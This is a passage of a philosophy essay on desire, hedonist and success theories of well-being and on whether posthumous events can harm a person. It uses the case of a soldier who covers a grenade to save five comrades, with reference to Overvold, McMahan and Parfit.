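We can also give up the desire theory of well-being and keep the event-based function as a theory of choice. In *On the Refutation of Utilitarianism*, Gauthier (1982) uses "value" to mean utility, a measure of a person's considered preferences among possible states of affairs. He notes that Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer one's acknowledged lesser good to one's greater, and that this claim is inconsistent if "good" just means "utility". If a person's good is something else, the claim makes sense, and the soldier may be an example of someone who prefers a lesser good.

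The philosopher David Sobel objects to a model of well-being that ties a person's welfare as closely to preferences stemming from team spirit, patriotism or morality as to narrowly self-serving ones. Like Overvold, he argues that the model leaves no room for clear-headed self-sacrifice. The figures 72 and 44 are enough to predict what the soldier will do, whichever account of well-being is correct.

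We need another theory of how well his life goes. Overvold mentions hedonism, which would define self-sacrifice as a voluntary act that the person correctly believes will bring him less pleasure, on balance, than he could have had. Adding up the value of the soldier's experiences failed to explain his choice, but on this theory it can measure how much he loses by it. Even if guilt over the deaths of the five halved the value of every waking hour, sheltering would be worth 175,200 ordinary hours to him, while covering the grenade is worth about 0.

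If the guilt would make the soldier's life worse than −73,000 in total, a hedonist has to say that dying was best for him and that he made no sacrifice. Heathwood takes the same view of someone who gives to charity when guilt over not giving would have left him worse off.

Overvold doesn't favour hedonism, because knowledge and achievement also seem worth having for their own sake. Whichever theory we choose, separating well-being from preference makes well-being harder for economists to measure, because they can observe choices far more easily than how good a life is. But as Heathwood remarks, making welfare easier to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare more likely to be true.

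### Benefit and harm after death

If the five live, does their survival benefit the soldier who died for it? McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), distinguishes three principles that bear on this:

- The *Narrow Experience Requirement*: an event can be bad for a person only if he experiences it as bad.
- The *Wide Experience Requirement*: an event can be bad for someone only if it affects his conscious experience in some way.
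- The *Existence Requirement*: a person can suffer a misfortune only if he exists when it occurs.

The narrow requirement implies that the soldier's own death isn't bad for him, since he never experiences being dead. The wide requirement allows it to be bad, because it ends his experience. If all three are extended to benefits as well as harms, they imply that what happens to the five after the blast is neither good nor bad for him if they survive and he doesn't.

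McMahan rejects the narrow requirement by citing cases in which people long for admiration and believe they have it, while others ridicule them behind their backs. He points out that these cases count just as strongly against the wide requirement. A defender of the wide requirement can reply, using Overvold's argument, that our horror at being deceived, like our reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine, shows that we *want* not to be deceived, and that a thing isn't good for us just because we want it.

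The best-known case on the defender's side is Parfit's. He imagines meeting a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal, and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit hearing of it. If every satisfied desire benefits us, the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

Barrett points out that the stranger's cure would seem to do Parfit no good even if he had kept hoping for it and someone told him about it. So Parfit's ignorance of the cure doesn't seem to explain why it does him no good. The reason may be that the stranger's health has so little to do with Parfit's own life. The soldier's life was more closely connected to the five men he died trying to save.

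Another of Parfit's cases is closer to the soldier's. An exile who wants above all to be a good parent can never get news of his children, whose lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, this is bad for him even though he never knows. If instead an avalanche kills one of his children, it isn't bad for him on this theory, because his desire for the child to be safe wasn't about his own life. By the same standard, the survival of the five benefits a soldier who wanted to *save* them, because it makes his last act a success, but not one who wanted only that they live.

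Parfit argues that it can't matter whether the exile has died by the time his children's lives go wrong. His death only ensures that he will never find out, and we have already agreed that not finding out makes no difference. McMahan makes a similar point about a man on a remote island whose life's work collapses at home shortly before a shark kills him. It is hard to believe that he would have escaped this misfortune if the collapse had come shortly after his death. Likewise, if the blast kills both the soldier and the five, it would be strange for his failure to be a misfortune for him only if they died a moment before he did.

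The strongest reply is that nothing that happens after the soldier's death can harm him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* sets out the argument for an opponent of posthumous harm. On this argument, an event can harm us only if it affects us, and it can affect us only by having a causal effect on us. It can't do that after we have ceased to exist or before it happens.

A believer in posthumous harm should deny that harm always requires a causal effect. If the five die, the soldier's last three seconds don't change, but it becomes true that his attempt failed. A sceptic will say this doesn't matter, because any later event makes something new true of the dead. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, and nobody thinks this harms Confucius. The believer has to explain why a failed rescue is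 different, and the obvious explanation is that the soldier was trying to rescue the five.

That is a reasonable answer for someone who already thinks success matters in itself, but a hedonist has no reason to accept it. Sheltering is better for the soldier either way. If we ignore the fate of the five in the two outcomes where he dies, each has a balance of −10 instead of 20 or −40. The value of covering the grenade then falls from 14 to −10, while sheltering is still worth 428.

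### A hedonist about well-being can accept desires for events

Let W(w) be how good a world-state w is for the soldier. As before, U(w) is its utility to him and e(w) is everything he experiences in it. Hedonism about well-being implies that

W(w) = W(w′) whenever e(w) = e(w′)

The reduction makes the same claim about U. A person can accept the claim about W and reject the one about U, because they concern different functions. A hedonist says that if the soldier dies on the grenade, W is the same whether the five live or die. He can still say that U is 80 if they live and 0 if they die.

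To get a contradiction, we would have to add that whenever the soldier prefers one world-state to another, the one he prefers is better for him. Overvold's argument counts against this assumption, and hedonism about well-being does not require it.

A soldier who believes that only pleasure makes a life go well could still cover the grenade, though it brings him no pleasure, so that the five can have pleasure in their lives. Suppose each of the five also has 292,000 ordinary waking hours ahead of him. Covering the grenade raises their chance of living by 0.7, so together they gain an expected 0.7 × 5 × 292,000 = 1,022,000 hours, while the soldier loses at most 292,000.
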